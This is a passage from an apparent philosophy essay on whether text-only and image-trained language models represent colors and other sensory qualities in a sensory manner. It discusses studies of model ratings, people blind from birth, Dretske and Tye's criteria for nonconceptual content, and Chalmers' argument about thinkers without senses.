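The result for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human group had a correlation of only 0.46. The human ratings for pitch and consonants were new, so the models couldn't have memorized them. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

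But high correlations don't require anything like hearing or seeing. The prompts gave colors as codes, such as #FF0000 for red. A program could compare these numbers and rate #FF4000 as closer to red than #0000FF, without representing how any of the colors looks. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it wrote about octaves and frequency ratios for pitch, and about hue and brightness for color. A model's explanation may not describe what produced its ratings, but these explanations show that GPT-4 had enough theory to work out many of the answers.

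A second experiment asked people and models to choose one of 15 color names for each of 330 colors. GPT-4 grouped the same color codes differently in Russian and in English. In Russian, it used separate words for darker and lighter blues, as Russian speakers do. In English, it called 46 colors turquoise, while people did so for only 15. Each code specifies an exact shade, but the answers follow a community's way of grouping shades. A model could learn that grouping from what people say about colors even if it represented nothing about how the colors look.

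### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

Models do less well when asked how strongly people associate words with their senses and bodies. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 4,400 words, with questions such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images.

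For each model and each kind of rating, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. For ratings that weren't directly about the senses or movement, such as how exciting a word is, they found no sign that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 cases. The same was true in only 4 of 24 cases for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those cases came from GPT-4.

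Later work suggests that the shortfall depends partly on the model. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that larger GPT models' sensory ratings mostly resembled people's, while GPT-3.5's did not. A model can also improve a great deal without new images or sounds. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini to give the ratings that people give. The correlation between its arrangement of words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58.

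Learning to produce such ratings is unlikely to give a model a sense of smell. A high smell rating for "flower" means that people experience flowers partly through smell, but it doesn't describe what flowers smell like. Better ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model represents anything in a sensory manner. The poor ratings of earlier models are also weak evidence that they lacked sensory representations, because a person with an excellent sense of smell could be bad at guessing other people's ratings.

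A more informative test might be whether a model uses sensory information without being asked. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts, and their answers differed consistently from people's in how they related these concepts to sensory and other experience. Yet the researchers also found features inside Gemma models that corresponded to some of these kinds of experience, so a model may have this information but use it differently from a person. The test is limited because the answers are only words, and someone could mention the warmth of friendship out of habit, without drawing on sensory information.

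### People blind from birth

Citing two studies, Abdou and colleagues say that people blind from birth showed a striking understanding of the similarities among colors (Saysani and colleagues, 2018) and of the colors of objects (Kim and colleagues, 2020). These findings suggest that people born blind can acquire coherent knowledge of colors, contrary to a view inspired by empiricist philosophers such as Locke and Hume.

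People blind from birth presumably learn much of what they know about color from what sighted people say. If a woman blind from birth says that orange is more like red than like blue, nobody concludes that she has seen orange. The same answer from a language model is therefore no reason to think that anything looks orange to it. The comparison also supports defenders of text-only training, because it shows how much language can teach about colors to someone who has never seen them.

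But the comparison doesn't show that text alone is enough even for thinking about colors, because blind people have other senses. A blind person can hold a tomato while someone says that it is red, or notice that a black car roof gets hotter in the sun than a white one. Xu and colleagues point out that people without sight can draw on touch and internal sensations, which are correlated with visual knowledge. A text-only model has none of these connections to color, so if its states are about colors, something else must explain how.

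The comparison also doesn't show that the model lacks color experience. We infer that blind people lack it from what we know about their eyes and what they tell us about their experience, not from their answers about color, which can be very good. We have no similarly well-understood evidence for a language model, and its descriptions of its own experience may repeat what people have written about theirs.

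### Are continuous activations nonconceptual?

Someone might argue that a text-only model represents colors in a sensory manner because of how it stores them. Although words are discrete, the model's activations are lists of numbers that vary almost continuously. These activations might therefore represent colors more as a picture does than as a sentence does, and so count as nonconceptual.

This argument confuses the properties of a representation with the properties of what it represents. The voltages in a digital chip vary continuously, but the chip uses them to represent only 0 or 1. An image file stores a photograph as discrete numbers but can represent millions of shades. Neurons fire at continuously varying rates both when someone sees red and when they think about it, so continuity can't distinguish the two.

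A better version of the argument would say that small differences between a model's activations represent small differences between shades. A result from Abdou and colleagues is weaker evidence for this than it might seem, because much of its fine detail came from people who had looked at the colors. The researchers could predict the positions of 330 color samples in CIELAB fairly accurately from a weighted sum of activations. But the models had activations only for words, so the researchers represented each sample by averaging the activations for all the words that 51 people had used for it. If 40 people called a sample green and 11 called it turquoise, the average would be about four-fifths of the way from the activation for "turquoise" to the activation for "green".

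Dretske's and Tye's own accounts don't help the argument much either. Dretske's test is whether a representation is innate. If training a language model is like learning, none of its color states are innate. If training is like evolution, all of them are innate, but so are its states for chess openings and tax law, which nobody would call sensory.

Tye's criterion seems to be whether someone can recognize the same property again. A text-only model that reads the code #DC143C can recognize it a hundred pages later, which suggests that the model's representation is conceptual. So a color code may let a model pick out a specific shade but make it less likely that the model represents the shade as vision does. Lycan's appeal to the role of each sense doesn't help, because nothing in text-only training obviously gives a state the role that visual states play in people.

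### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a model without senses could in principle think, although he takes no position on whether today's language models do. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never been able to sense anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, in which a man comes into existence floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. Avicenna thought the man would know that he exists without knowing that he has a body.

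Chalmers starts with a being that has no senses but judges that one plus one is two. We can apparently conceive of such a being, and he thinks we should accept that it is possible unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The strongest reason would be a discovery that thinking has a hidden nature involving sensing, but he finds that the usual theories support only weaker claims. For example, concepts such as *red* plausibly depend on the senses, but the evidence that *two* does is much less convincing. The argument depends on how far one trusts what seems conceivable, and Chalmers says it is far from conclusive.

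Even if pure thinkers are possible, they could have only a partial concept of red. Chalmers compares them to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly and answer questions about it, partly because she relies on other people's use of it. But she doesn't know what it is like to see red. A pure thinker could similarly know how red relates to other colors.

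Language would extend what such a being could think about. Chalmers argues that it could acquire the concept of Barack Obama from sentences about him, much as people do from newspapers, and that it could learn the concept of water from sentences too. But he doesn't think sentences would give it a full concept of red. His account therefore suggests that text could be enough for thinking about a color, but not for representing it in a sensory manner.

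Someone might reply that the thinking could itself be conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether thoughts have a character of their own, beyond the images and inner speech that accompany them. Turner (2020), in *The Cognitive Phenomenology Argument for Disembodied AI Consciousness*, describes two people who hear the same English sentence, which only one of them understands. Their experiences seem to differ even if the sounds are the same. But as Joseph Levine objects, this may show only that understanding changes how a sound seems. It doesn't show that anyone could experience understanding without any sensory experience.

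Turner therefore considers meditation and sensory deprivation. A person aware only of their thoughts, with no images, sounds or bodily feelings, would have conscious thought without sensory experience. Turner infers that consciousness doesn't require sensory processing and that an AI system could, in principle, be conscious without a body. The inference seems too quick. A lifetime of sensing has shaped the meditator's brain, which still receives signals from the body. Conscious thought might occur without sensory experience even though both depend on such a brain.

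Even if a text-only model did have conscious thoughts about red, they wouldn't give it the sensory character of seeing red.

### What would images add?

Several of the studies above compared text-only models with models that had also learned from images.

| Study | Text only | Text and images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA | VisualBERT, VideoBERT | No major difference in preliminary tests |
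| Marjieh and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 usually better, but its gain for color was no larger than for pitch or taste |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5, PaLM | GPT-4, Gemini | Closer match to people on visual ratings |

The results are hard to interpret because the models differ in more than whether they were trained on images. Marjieh and colleagues attribute GPT-4's gains to richer training text, since images can't easily explain better judgments of pitch. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's as well as people's agreed with each other on four of the six senses, and at least three of those four were nonvisual. They suggest that learning from images may also help with related senses such as touch, but a generally better model could produce the same result.

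These studies also test knowledge, which people can have without seeing. Chalmers doubts that an ideal reasoner in Mary's position could answer any new questions after leaving the room, even though she would have new experiences. By the same reasoning, images could give a model something sensory without improving its answers about color. So the small gains don't show that images add nothing sensory.

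Images could help a model's states be about colors, because photographs depend on colored surfaces more directly than sentences do. But the experiments on color constancy showed that a model trained on images might still represent pixel values or relations among them.

Images could also help a model pick out specific shades, including shades that have no common name. How much they help depends on the training task. A model that only has to match photographs with captions such as "a red car" can treat all reds alike, whereas one that fills in missing parts of photographs has to get the particular red right.

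It is less clear whether images would lead a model to represent colors in a sensory way. Chalmers notes that a model processes images and text in much the same way, as sequences of numbers, and that someone could write out an image file as text and give it to a text-only model. It is hard to see why such a small change of format should determine whether a model has sensory representations. He considers three answers: neither text-only models nor models with image input have them, both can, or only models with image input do, because images play a different role in them. He tentatively prefers the view that both can, at least when the text-only model processes an image written out as text.

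That view concerns a model that can process such a translation well. Ordinary training text probably contains few photographs written out as numbers, so reading novels and news reports may not give a model this ability. The answer that only models with image input qualify also has some merit. If a model relied on images as evidence of what is present and treated text more cautiously, its image states would play a role closer to that of vision.

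Such states could meet more of Dretske's and Tye's conditions than states that come from ordinary text. They affect what the model writes next, so they may be poised to influence its beliefs, if it has any. They might also be nonconceptual in Tye's sense. To test this, a researcher could show a model a specific shade of red and later ask it to find that shade on a chart of very similar ones.

The result would depend on whether the first image stayed in the model's input. If it did, the model could compare the image directly with the chart and might succeed every time. If the researcher removed the image and kept only the conversation, the model would have to rely on whatever it had written about the color. Tye's criterion assumes a memory like ours, which keeps some of what we saw but loses the exact shade. To apply it to a model, someone would first have to decide which condition counts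 as remembering.
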